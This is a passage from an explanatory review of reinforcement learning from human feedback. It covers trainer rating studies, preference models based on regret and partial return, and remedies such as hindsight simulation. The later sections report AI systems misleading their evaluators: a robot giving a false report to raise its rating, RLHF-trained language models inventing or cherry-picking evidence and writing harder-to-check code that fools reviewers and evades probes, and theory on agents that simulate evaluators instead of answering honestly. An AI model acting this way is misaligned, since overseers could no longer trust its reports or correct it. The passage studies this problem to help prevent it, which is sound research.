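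In the two-step example, an agent that keeps finishing now earns +1 at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, finishing is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, while circling is still worth 25.4. At 0.5, the values are 2 and 1. The general reason is that adding a constant $c$ to every rating in an endless task adds the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, to the return of every policy, so a generous trainer and a strict one can teach the same behaviour.

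The robots used an algorithm called VI-TAMER. It learns a model of the trainer's ratings, $\hat R_H$, as TAMER does, but treats the predicted ratings as immediate rewards and plans ahead with them. The planning method, value iteration, goes through the cells of the board and updates the value of each one:

$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\Bigl[\hat R_H(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Bigr].$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from cell $s$ to cell $s'$, which the robot knows from the start. VI-TAMER swept the whole board about 40 times per step, so the robot nearly always chose the best action under its current model of the ratings. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute failures to the robot's objective rather than to slow learning.

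Knox and Stone repeated the experiment with 107 new trainers. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 steps. At 0.9, 14 of 20 did. At 1, where the sum of rewards in an endless task may not be finite, 12 of 23 did. Performance no longer depended on the discount factor as long as it was below 1. According to Knox and Stone, the robots at 0.99 were the first to learn successfully from human reward while looking far ahead.

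VI-TAMER treats trainers' ratings as immediate rewards, but its success does not show that trainers meant them that way. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, point out that a trainer could simply give +1 whenever the robot does what she would have done and −1 whenever it doesn't. Some participants described strategies like this. In a continuing task, the robot that always does what she wants then collects the most reward at any discount factor below 1, so making the task continuing mainly reduced the harm of misinterpreting the ratings.

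Knox and Stone also tested whether the far-sighted robots had learned about the goal as well as the route. They started each successfully trained robot from ten different cells off the best route and gave it 100 steps to reach the water. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots succeeded from all ten cells, and robots with lower discount factors did worse. When the researchers blocked the route two cells below the water, 9 of the 19 robots at 0.99 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower discount factors.

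Knox and Stone take this as evidence that far-sighted robots learn about the goal itself. The first test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a robot with a map can plan its way back to a stretch of highly rated steps without having learned why the trainer liked them. Knox and Stone also acknowledge that the groups may have visited different cells during training. The blocked route is a harder test, and fewer than half of the robots passed it. In both tests, some of the foresight came from the robot's map rather than from the trainer.

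The remedy may not work on larger problems, where an agent cannot update every state many times a second. Knox and Stone tried a version of VI-TAMER that mostly updates cells near the robot. In the continuing task, robots using this version took an average of 272 steps to first reach the water, compared with 93 for ordinary VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone again attribute this to the bias towards praise. Every cell starts with a value of 0, and the cells near the robot soon gather positive ratings, so the robot values familiar places more highly than unexplored ones and stays where it is.

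### The same step after good and bad behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH after an experiment in which participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The researchers told participants that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The bad dog walked straight through the green cells, the alright dog went around them by a longer route that began with a step to the left, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route.

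After each step, participants rated it on a slider from −50 (an electric shock) through 0 (doing nothing) to +50 (treats). Each dog behaved in its usual way for the first two walks, and every dog took the alright route on the third. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of the third walk.

| First two walks | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
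| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step and the rest of the third walk were the same for everyone, but participants tended to praise the dog that had been bad and punish the other two, and the difference between the bad dog and each of the others was significant. The ratings therefore cannot be fixed rewards for a step or fixed values of where it leads. If participants had used each dog's habits to estimate its return, they should have rated the bad dog lowest, because it seemed least likely to finish the walk well.

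Advantages fit the ratings better, but not perfectly. The step was an improvement for the bad dog and a deterioration for the good one, so their ratings have the same signs as their advantages. An alright dog that repeats its usual route does exactly as well as expected, so its advantage is 0. But participants gave it −18.3 on average, which is significantly below 0 and no better than the good dog's rating. They may have been annoyed that it had not improved after two rounds of feedback. These results are good evidence for COACH's premise that past behaviour affects ratings, but not for its stronger assumption that ratings are advantages.

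The experiment also doesn't show how far ahead participants looked. A participant could praise a bad dog for its first step to the left after noticing only that it was no longer heading straight through the green cells.

### Teaching a dog to stay out of the garden

Two papers test most directly what people think they are doing when they reward a learner: *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) and its longer successor, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). The second paper includes the first paper's two experiments and adds five more, so the shared results are not independent confirmation.

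The researchers compared two hypotheses. If people use feedback as reinforcement, they expect the learner to want as much reward as possible, and they set up incentives that make the right behaviour pay. If they use it as communication, they expect the learner to treat a reward as a sign that the action was correct. Ho and colleagues represented the second kind of learner as one that tries to infer the teacher's target policy $\pi^*$ from the history $h_t$ of states, actions and feedback:

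$$P(\pi^*\mid h_t)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t}P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*).$$

The first factor is how likely the learner thought each policy was before training. The product measures how well each policy explains the feedback $f_i$ received so far. If the learner expects praise for nine in ten correct steps and one in ten wrong ones, one praised step multiplies the odds of a policy that includes that step by nine, relative to a policy that does not.

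The reward maximiser exploits positive circuits. The other learner gains nothing from repeated praise for the same steps, because it uses ratings only to infer which steps are correct. If people create positive circuits and leave them in place, their ratings suit the second learner better.

The task took place on a board of nine tiles. A dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right corner by walking up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were a garden it had to avoid. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated all 24 possible moves, one at a time, on a scale from −1 (a mild shock) to +1 (treats). A different dog made each move, so participants could not respond to a dog's history.

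Ho and colleagues chose one loop in advance. The dog follows the path for three steps, turns down into the garden, takes another step there and returns to the start. A teacher who gives +1 for every correct step and −1 for every wrong one would give the dog a total of +2 per round. The participants' ratings for the loop totalled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 participants gave a positive total. The researchers also calculated how a reward maximiser with a discount factor of 0.99 would behave given each person's ratings, and it went round in a loop in 38 of 39 cases.

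A teacher might create such loops because she thinks a dog cares only about its next reward. The two hypotheses make the same prediction for a myopic learner. To check this, the researchers asked participants which sequences of feedback a dog would like. Of the 39 participants, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing. Most therefore recognised that a dog might accept some punishment to get later rewards, even though their own ratings let it do so.

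In the 2019 analysis, participants rated the dog's steps in different ways. Fifteen rewarded steps towards the house and punished wrong steps, as the communication hypothesis predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. Ho and colleagues call this "state training". From these ratings, the dog could learn where it is allowed to be but not how to reach the house. Only 5 of the 16 left out the house when they described the task, so most had understood the goal. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first and to go to the house later. Both groups used the same slider, so a learning algorithm would receive ratings of progress and ratings of permissibility as the same kind of number.

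The loops did not depend on the slider's mixture of shocks, treats and words. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale of physical rewards and punishments and half used only praise and scolding. A positive circuit was created by 36 of the 40 people using the physical scale and 35 of the 40 using the verbal one.

### Teaching one dog over time

Rating isolated steps is an unusual way to train anything, so another experiment had 37 people teach a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, but most believed it was responding to them. Their estimates of its ability had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. This gives some support to COACH's assumption that a trainer can judge a policy from the agent's behaviour, though the dog's habits were easy to see.

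On the last day the dog walked the loop, and the total feedback people gave it was still positive on average, at +0.67. But only 24 of 37 participants gave a positive total, and rewards for correct steps had been shrinking since the third day. Ho and colleagues then ran a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven days before walking the loop. The average total was +0.19, not significantly different from 0.

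This makes the case against reinforcement weaker than the first experiment suggests. The teachers may have been weaning the dog off rewards, which would also reduce the incentive to loop. Ho and colleagues reply that anyone trying to remove the loop could easily have made its total clearly negative, and that other loops may have remained. Their reply has some support, since correct steps along the path still earned 0.43 on average at the end. That average also fits poorly with the advantage reading, which predicts ratings of 0 by then.

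In the last three experiments, people trained virtual learners that did respond to their feedback. The learners used six algorithms, four that maximised reward and two that inferred the policy the teacher was trying to teach. The researchers varied how the learners explored and presented them as either dogs or preschool children. From the whole series, Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards and punishments as communication.

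The model comparison supports a narrower claim because, as Ho and colleagues stress, the two models describe learners rather than the people teaching them. If ratings mislead a reward maximiser, the person who gave them probably did not design them for one, but she may not have been thinking about correctness either. The comparison also leaves out learners that treat ratings as action values or advantages. Ratings of either kind can create a loop when an algorithm adds them up as rewards, so a loop is not evidence of whether the ratings are action values, advantages or plain signals of correctness.

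Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, offer a theoretical reason for people to teach this way. They distinguish the reward of an experience from the value of an action. In one example, a toddler struggles to open a box, and her mother smiles and then leaves the room. If the smile were just a reward, the child should lose interest once nobody is there to smile, but if it is a sign that she is on the way to opening the box, she has a reason to continue. They argue that feedback is useful because it conveys the teacher's knowledge of the future. Their argument concerns how social learning ought to work and rests on familiar examples, so it does not show that any particular trainer looked ahead.

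### Did the trainers count the future?

Positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn more praise than criticism, are not enough to show whether a trainer is considering long-term consequences. A trainer might praise each step because it looks like progress or because she knows where it leads. In either case, an agent that adds up her praise would get stuck repeating the loop to collect more.

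The myopic robots in the episodic task provide better evidence. All 10 reached the water five times. These robots had a discount factor of 0, so they always took the step with the highest predicted rating. The walls forced a winding route of 19 steps on a board of 30 cells, so some steps must have led away from the water. A trainer who judged steps by their distance from the water would have rated these lower, and one who reported the task's immediate reward, say −1 for every step before the water, would have rated all steps the same. The robots could succeed because their trainers mostly preferred the steps that would eventually lead to the water.

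That result fits approval feedback best, but there are two reasons for caution. Walls left few possible moves in many cells, so ranking the steps correctly was not very hard. And people who had a myopic robot may have learned during practice that only step-by-step guidance worked. Knox and Stone suspect that trainers adjust to the algorithm, and the extra criticism that far-sighted robots received is consistent with this.

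The dog experiments are less informative about foresight, since every correct step also brought the dog closer to the house, but they do show that people differ in how they give feedback. The 15 participants who signalled correct steps distinguished a step forward from a step back along the path, while the 16 who used state training mostly did not. An algorithm that used the second group's ratings as action values would therefore wrongly treat them as forecasts.

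The experiment with the bad, alright and good dogs shows that a rating may also reflect the agent's past. A trainer can consider the future and still rate the same action differently from one day to the next, because she is also responding to whether the agent has improved. Participants did not compare actions, so the experiment does not show whether their ranking of the actions changes too.

Consequences were easy to foresee in all of these tasks because participants could see the whole board and the agent's moves had predictable results. The dog needed four steps to reach the house, and the robot's shortest route took about 15 seconds. No participant had to predict what would happen a month later, how a person affected by the agent might react, or anything comparable to a queue that a delivery robot's trainer cannot see. The evidence supports the claim that people sometimes consider later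 consequences when these are easy to see.

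## Experiments with people who compare recorded behaviour

Recorded clips let researchers test whether people judge only what an agent gains within a clip or also what it could still gain afterwards.

### Three accounts of a choice

The Bradley-Terry model predicts a choice from the difference between the scores of two segments, but researchers disagree about what the score should be. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return an agent can expect from state $s$ if it acts as well as possible from then on. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then acts as well as possible. For a segment of $n$ steps that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_n$, with no discounting, the accounts are:

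| Account | Score of a segment | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t$ | Rewards inside the segment |
| Regret | $-\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\bigl[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr]$ | How far each action falls short of the best one |
| Change in expected return | $\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V^*(s_n)-V^*(s_0)$ | Rewards inside the segment and the change in the agent's prospects |

Regret is the sum without the minus sign, so 0 is perfect and higher numbers are worse. Regret compares an action with the best action available, whereas COACH's advantages compare it with what the agent usually does.

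*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between partial return and regret with a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return account predicts that people choose each clip equally often. Suppose the robot starts five steps from the goal, so its best possible return is −5. After two steps towards the goal, it has lost 2 points and must lose 3 more, so its regret is 0. After two steps away, it has lost 2 points and must lose at least 7 more, so its regret is 4. The regret account predicts that people choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the goal 98 per cent of the time.

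For the delivery robot, the predictions of partial return change with the length of the clips, as before, but those of regret do not. If only speed counts, they are:

| The clips show | Partial return, Routes A and B | People choose Route A | Regret, Routes A and B | People choose Route A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first step | −1 and −1 | 50% | 0 and 2 | 88% |
| Two steps | 8 and −2 | Over 99% | 0 and 2 | 88% |
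| The whole delivery | 8 and 6 | 88% | 0 and 2 | 88% |

Under the regret account, the prediction stays the same because the robot's only mistake is to set off on Route B, and every clip includes that step.

Regret and change in expected return always agree in a deterministic environment, because $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals $r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})$ and summing over the steps cancels every state value except the first and the last. They can differ when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from the same paper, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is the better decision because it is worth 0.5 on average.

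| Clip | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gambles and wins | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Gambles and loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |

A person who judges by change in expected return prefers the gamble only when it succeeds, while a person who judges by regret prefers it even when it fails, because it was the right decision at the time. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the researcher words the question.

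### A van, a destination and some sheep

To find out which account describes real choices, the researchers built a driving task on a ten-by-ten grid. A van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the trip. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1 more. The researchers wanted people to be able to spot bad driving easily but often struggle to find the best route.

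Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules by driving the van around practice maps. The instructions described the rewards as sums of money and told participants that the goal was to earn as much as possible. Participants then drove twice on the map used in the study and compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each up to three moves long. For each pair, they could choose a clip, call the two the same or answer that they couldn't tell. The researchers purposely chose many pairs for which partial return and regret favour different clips.

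Of the 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 because of their answers to a comprehension test and another 35 because they had at least once preferred a clip with a sheep collision to one without. This left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. The exclusions make sense in a study of how people use rewards they understand, but they also removed many of the people who were worst at judging consequences.

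The researchers measured each account by its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, on comparisons they had not used for fitting. They also fitted a flexible account that could give any weight to the value of the starting position, the rewards in the clip and the value of the final position. In the table, the weight on the rewards is always 1.

| Account | Weight on start value | Weight on end value | Loss |
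|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance for every pair | – | – | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0 | 0 | 0.620 |
| Regret | −1 | 1 | 0.573 |
| Weights fitted to the choices | −0.53 | 0.94 | 0.548 |

Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither predicted them well. Based on the losses, regret typically gave a probability of about 56 per cent to the answers people chose, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, did not improve any of the predictions.

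Judging by the fitted weights, participants gave the value of the van's final position almost as much weight as the rewards in the clip. That value consists entirely of rewards the van had not yet received, so their choices reflected what could happen after the clip ended. In a simpler check that compared only pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

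People gave the starting position only about half the weight it would have if they had judged by regret. They therefore gave the van some credit for being in a good place, even if it had started there. A van that wastes a move near the destination can look better to them than one that drives perfectly from the far corner.

### Better predictions and better policies

Knox and colleagues also considered what a learner could recover from unlimited comparisons if people followed one account exactly. They call an account identifiable if the reward function that best fits the answers always has the same optimal policies as the true one. The regret account is identifiable because a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. People would therefore rank optimal segments above all others, and the learner could use the ranking to find the best actions in every state.

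Partial return does not always meet this requirement. In the gamble above, people who never make mistakes rank the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss. They would give the same ranking if the win were worth 9 instead of 11, although the gamble would then be a bad decision. Mistakes would help the learner, because people confuse options more often when their values are close, so the error rate shows how large the difference is. When trips vary in length, the undetermined constant also becomes a problem, which Christiano's group avoided by fixing the length of episodes. Comparisons of single-step clips give no information about the discount factor.

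These proofs concern how informative people's answers would be under each account, so they cannot show which account people follow. The researchers also trained reward functions on the human comparisons, calculated the best policy for each and scored it with the true rewards, on a scale from 0 for random driving to 1 for perfect driving. With several hundred comparisons or more, learners drove nearly perfectly under both accounts. With batches of roughly 20 to 90 comparisons, learners that assumed regret reached nearly perfect driving more often.

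Partial return led to such a high score only when the data included clips in which the trip ended before the third move. With the 1,437 comparisons from the first round of data collection, it led to a score of −12.7, while regret led to 0.999. The researchers then collected more comparisons, including some with these clips, and fixed the reward for any time after the end of the trip at 0, which anchored the constant. When they removed only the pairs with these clips, partial return's score fell back to −12.7.

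The learned policies are weaker evidence about people than the predictions are, because partial return was at a disadvantage even with simulated raters who followed it exactly. With 30 comparisons on each of 100 random maps, learners that assumed partial return drove nearly perfectly on 73 maps. Learners that assumed regret, with raters who followed regret, did so on 83. The researchers also tested the reward functions learned from people on 100 other maps with the same rewards and found no significant difference between partial return and regret.

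### When an algorithm takes advantages for rewards

If people judge by regret, most systems that learn from comparisons rely on the wrong account of how people judge. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) explains why many of these systems work well anyway.

The standard algorithm assigns a number to each step so that the sums over the clips explain people's choices. These numbers are rewards if people judge by partial return, but optimal advantages, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, if people judge by regret. The best action in a state has an optimal advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative one. The algorithm then passes these numbers to a reinforcement learning agent as if they were rewards.

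For the delivery robot, both steps of Route A have an optimal advantage of 0. The first step of Route B has an optimal advantage of −2, and its other three steps have 0. Using these advantages as rewards gives Route A a return of 0 and Route B a return of −2, so the robot still learns the faster route. In general, the agent's return can never exceed 0, and it equals 0 only if the agent takes a best action at every step. This is true at any discount factor, because no later reward can make up for a bad step.

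Knox and colleagues call such a reward function highly shaped, meaning the immediate reward already contains the information the agent needs about the future. This fits Christiano and colleagues' suggestion that their learned rewards were higher for behaviour that usually comes before high reward.

The argument assumes that the algorithm learns the advantages exactly. In practice it makes errors, which can include the undetermined constant. Suppose the algorithm adds 1.5 to every step. Waiting in the corridor wastes one step and has an optimal advantage of −1, so the robot receives 0.5 each time it waits, and a far-sighted robot would wait forever. This is another positive circuit, like the ones that trapped Knox and Stone's agents. An error in the other direction can make the robot end the task as soon as possible, whether or not it has delivered anything.

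Clips that end early reduce the problem, as they did in the van study. Knox and colleagues found that with such clips, mistakenly treating advantages as rewards made performance worse, but not catastrophically. Another remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from every score in that state, which makes the best action worth exactly 0 again. In 90 small grid worlds, agents that treated the corrected scores as rewards did as well as agents that simply chose the action with the highest score. Choosing the highest score is simpler because it needs no further reinforcement learning. TAMER also works this way, choosing the action with the highest learned rating.

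All the raters in these experiments were simulations that followed the regret account, so the results show what would happen if people did the same. They also mean that an agent's success is weak evidence of how its raters judged, because it could have learned the same behaviour from raters who looked ahead or from raters who judged only the clip. Wrongly assuming regret seems to do more harm than wrongly assuming partial return. In simulations for the 2022 paper, learners that assumed regret but received answers based on partial return did worse than learners with the reverse mismatch.

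The same reasoning suggests another way to interpret the training of language models. Many algorithms treat a single answer as the whole task even when the conversation continues, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to 0. This choice is arbitrary if the learned score is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because the evaluators have then already taken the rest of the conversation into account. To do so, they would have to think about where the conversation is going, and the simulations cannot test whether they do.

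### Changing how people choose

A designer can also keep the algorithm and try to change people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026), tested three ways of doing this with the van task:

- They displayed the partial return or the regret of each clip on the screen, without telling people to use it.
- They taught people to calculate one of these quantities and had them practise choosing by it, with feedback on their answers.
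- They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" and the other groups saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

In a further experiment, the researchers taught people using the van world and then tested them in a different one, where a spaceship crosses asteroid fields and the rewards have different values. The table shows how many choices matched the account they were trying to promote, compared with the control group.

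| Intervention | People per group | Matched partial return: control, then intervention | Matched regret: control, then intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Training, same world | 10 | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Training, new world | 10 | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched more choices than partial return did. This repeats the main finding of the van study with new participants, although some of the researchers were the same and three of the four experiments used the same van task.

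Every intervention significantly increased agreement with partial return. Agreement with regret rose significantly only when people saw the numbers or when their training and test took place in the same world. It was therefore easier to get people to ignore what happens after a clip than to get them to judge it more accurately, perhaps partly because people already leaned towards regret, which left less room for improvement.

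The training also shows that regret is harder to calculate than partial return. People who learned partial return had to work out only the van's "score so far", while people who learned regret had to work out its "biggest possible final score", which adds the most the van could still earn. (The two clips in each pair started from the same place, so the starting value made no difference.) In the spaceship experiment, the regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial return group (2.4 compared with 1.2 on a seven-point scale) and rated their own skill at the calculation lower (4.6 compared with 6.0). Yet they agreed more often with the rule they had learned (6.6 compared with 4.8). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the regret group was tired, and they suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead. The ratings fit that explanation, but they also suggest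 that people accept that the future should count even when it is hard to calculate.

The groups were very small. The significance tests treat each comparison as a separate observation, so ten people who each give 50 answers count as 500 observations, even though one person's answers are likely to be related. Exclusions may also have made the groups differ. In the experiment with training in the same world, the researchers excluded and replaced 9 of 19 people in both the control group and the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group. The regret training may have helped people pass the checks, or that group may have contained more careful people.

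Answers that fit an account better did not always produce better policies. In the van task, people trained to use partial return followed it more closely than the control group did, but the policies learned from their answers were worse. The researchers attribute this to partial return's problems with identifiability. In the spaceship experiment, regret training improved the learned policies without making people's choices fit regret better, so the improvement must have come from something other than a closer fit.

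In another version of the van task, the van could enter tunnels that moved it to another tunnel at random. Entering one was a good bet far from the destination and a bad bet close to it. Without intervention, change in expected return matched 67.8 per cent of choices and regret matched 65.9 per cent. These figures are too close to show whether people judge the decision or its outcome. Asking about better decision-making did not significantly change agreement with regret. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to promote change in expected return. It had no significant effect on agreement with that account, but by the likelihood measure it significantly moved people's choices towards regret. Designers therefore cannot assume that a question will have the effect its wording suggests.

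### Known and unknown consequences

As in the experiments with live trainers, participants could see the whole board and had learned the rules. The weight they gave to the van's final position therefore shows that people consider consequences they already know about, but not that they can predict unfamiliar ones.

People may prefer clips that end nearer the destination without calculating the value of the end position. Positions close to the destination and away from the sheep usually have a high value, so these preferences will often match the ones regret predicts. This shortcut works on a small board with one obvious goal. It would fail in a task where the best action looks like a step backwards, and the studies don't report such cases separately.

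The time scale was also short. The calculations did not discount later rewards, which is reasonable for a brief trip across a board. Knox and colleagues note that research in psychology and economics has found that people do not usually discount the future at the constant rate that a standard discount factor requires. When consequences take months to arrive, a learner would need to know how steeply its evaluators discount, and it cannot learn this from three-move clips.

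Showing people the regret of each clip would not solve the problem either. The researchers could calculate regret only because they knew the true rewards, and a designer who knew those would not need people's comparisons. Even when people could see the regret, about a quarter of their choices went against it.

The regret account also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour, which Knox and colleagues expect to be less true when people lack expertise. Suppose the delivery robot's trainer wrongly believes that the door at the end of Route A is locked, so she chooses Route B. A learner that treats her choices as accurate judgements of regret infers that something about Route A is bad in itself, and the robot would keep avoiding Route A even after she found out that the door was open. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a related account by Marklund and Van Roy that does not assume that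 people know how the world works or judge by the best possible policy, but they leave it for future work.

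## Training experiments on evaluators' foresight

Unlike the van in the clip studies, a chatbot or a robot that reports on its surroundings can talk to the people who judge it. When a rating depends on a prediction, such an agent can earn a higher rating by improving the outcome or by making the evaluator expect a better one.

Suppose the delivery robot's trainer cannot see the corridor and relies on the robot's report. She values a fast trip down an empty corridor at 8, a longer route at 6, and a trip in which the robot shoves people aside at −5.

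| What the robot does | What she expects | Her rating | What the trip is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the queue and takes Route B | A slow delivery | 6 | 6 |
| Reports an empty corridor and takes Route A | A fast delivery | 8 | −5 |

Her ratings are sensible given what she knows, but they train the robot to make the false report. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it.

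### Convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training leads models to mislead people. Earlier researchers had mostly provoked misleading behaviour on purpose, for example by instructing a model to deceive. Wen's group used a common RLHF process and separately measured whether answers were correct and whether people approved of them.

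In one task, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, and an evaluator had ten minutes to check it and could write and run tests. The researchers knew the correct judgment in both tasks, because several readers without a time limit had settled the answers to the questions and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

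For the passage questions, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two chatbot replies. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's verdicts correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

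Then 35 freelancers and 10 students judged the model's answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. False positives in the table are wrong answers that evaluators accepted, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
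|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely rose. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. According to Wen and colleagues, the trained model invented or cherry-picked evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Some passed every test the evaluators wrote but failed other tests.

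These results are stronger than most in this area because real people made the final judgements and earned more for being right. But the time limit probably affected the results a great deal. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which few people can read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely on the model's argument. In the programming task, the training reward also covered only two easy tests, by design. The evaluators were judging facts that somebody could already have checked, whereas a trainer who forecasts next month's consequences has nothing to look up. Her task is harder, so the problem is probably at least as bad for her, but the experiment does not measure it.

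The misleading answers were also hard to detect automatically. The researchers tried a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In an earlier study, this method had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model with a deliberately planted fault. On the models trained with RLHF, it did no better than chance.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) later gave a theoretical reason to expect such behaviour from capable agents in general. One of its theorems shows that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that an agent can learn, any sufficiently capable agent learns to simulate the evaluation instead of answering honestly. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 answers and makes predictable mistakes on 10. An honest agent satisfies her 90 times, while an agent that predicts her verdicts satisfies her 100 times. If she makes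 no mistakes during training but would make some later, both agents score 100, and training may produce either one. The theorems describe what high-scoring agents do but don't establish how quickly a real training process would produce one.

### Showing the evaluator an outcome

Two groups proposed remedies in January 2025. One group, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), proposed in *RLHS* that evaluators see an answer's consequences before rating it. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate them. They published the work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

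Their formal argument compares two estimates of how well a conversation will turn out for a user. Let $s$ be the true state of the world when the conversation ends, for example whether a television has the resolution the user needs. Let $z$ be the user's state of mind, and let $EU(s,z)$ be the utility she can expect if she acts on that state of mind in that world. The foresight value and the hindsight value are

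$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\bigl[EU(s,z)\bigr].$$

The foresight value averages over $b(\cdot\mid z)$, the user's own beliefs about the world. The conversation changes $z$, so a false claim can raise this value by changing what she believes. The hindsight value averages over $P^{W}$, the simulator's distribution over states of the world, which a false claim cannot affect if the simulator is not given the conversation. The chatbot can still influence what the user does, but this raises the hindsight value only if her choice turns out well in the simulation.

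A simulation also has to stop somewhere. If it runs for $N$ steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\underline r$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the largest possible return is 10, and the error after 50 steps is at most 0.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the error after 50 steps can still be 60. A short simulation is therefore adequate only for people who care little about the distant future or for decisions whose effects arrive early. The bound covers only what happens after the simulation stops and assumes that everything before that point is accurate.

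### A shop with hidden product details

The researchers trained chatbots to advise customers of an online shop, people choosing a restaurant and students choosing a course. One round of the shop task works as follows:

1. A simulated customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and would usually like to pay as little as possible. She sees three options without their features and asks the chatbot, which has the full details.
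2. She buys one option or leaves.
3. With immediate feedback, she now judges the service. With hindsight feedback, she first learns how her decision turned out.
4. She compares the conversation with one from another shop's chatbot and picks the better service.

The large language model Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, the evaluator and the simulator of outcomes. The chatbots were much smaller models, and the researchers trained them on 10,000 comparisons per task. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that works with a separate reward model, and DPO, which adjusts the chatbot directly to fit the comparisons.

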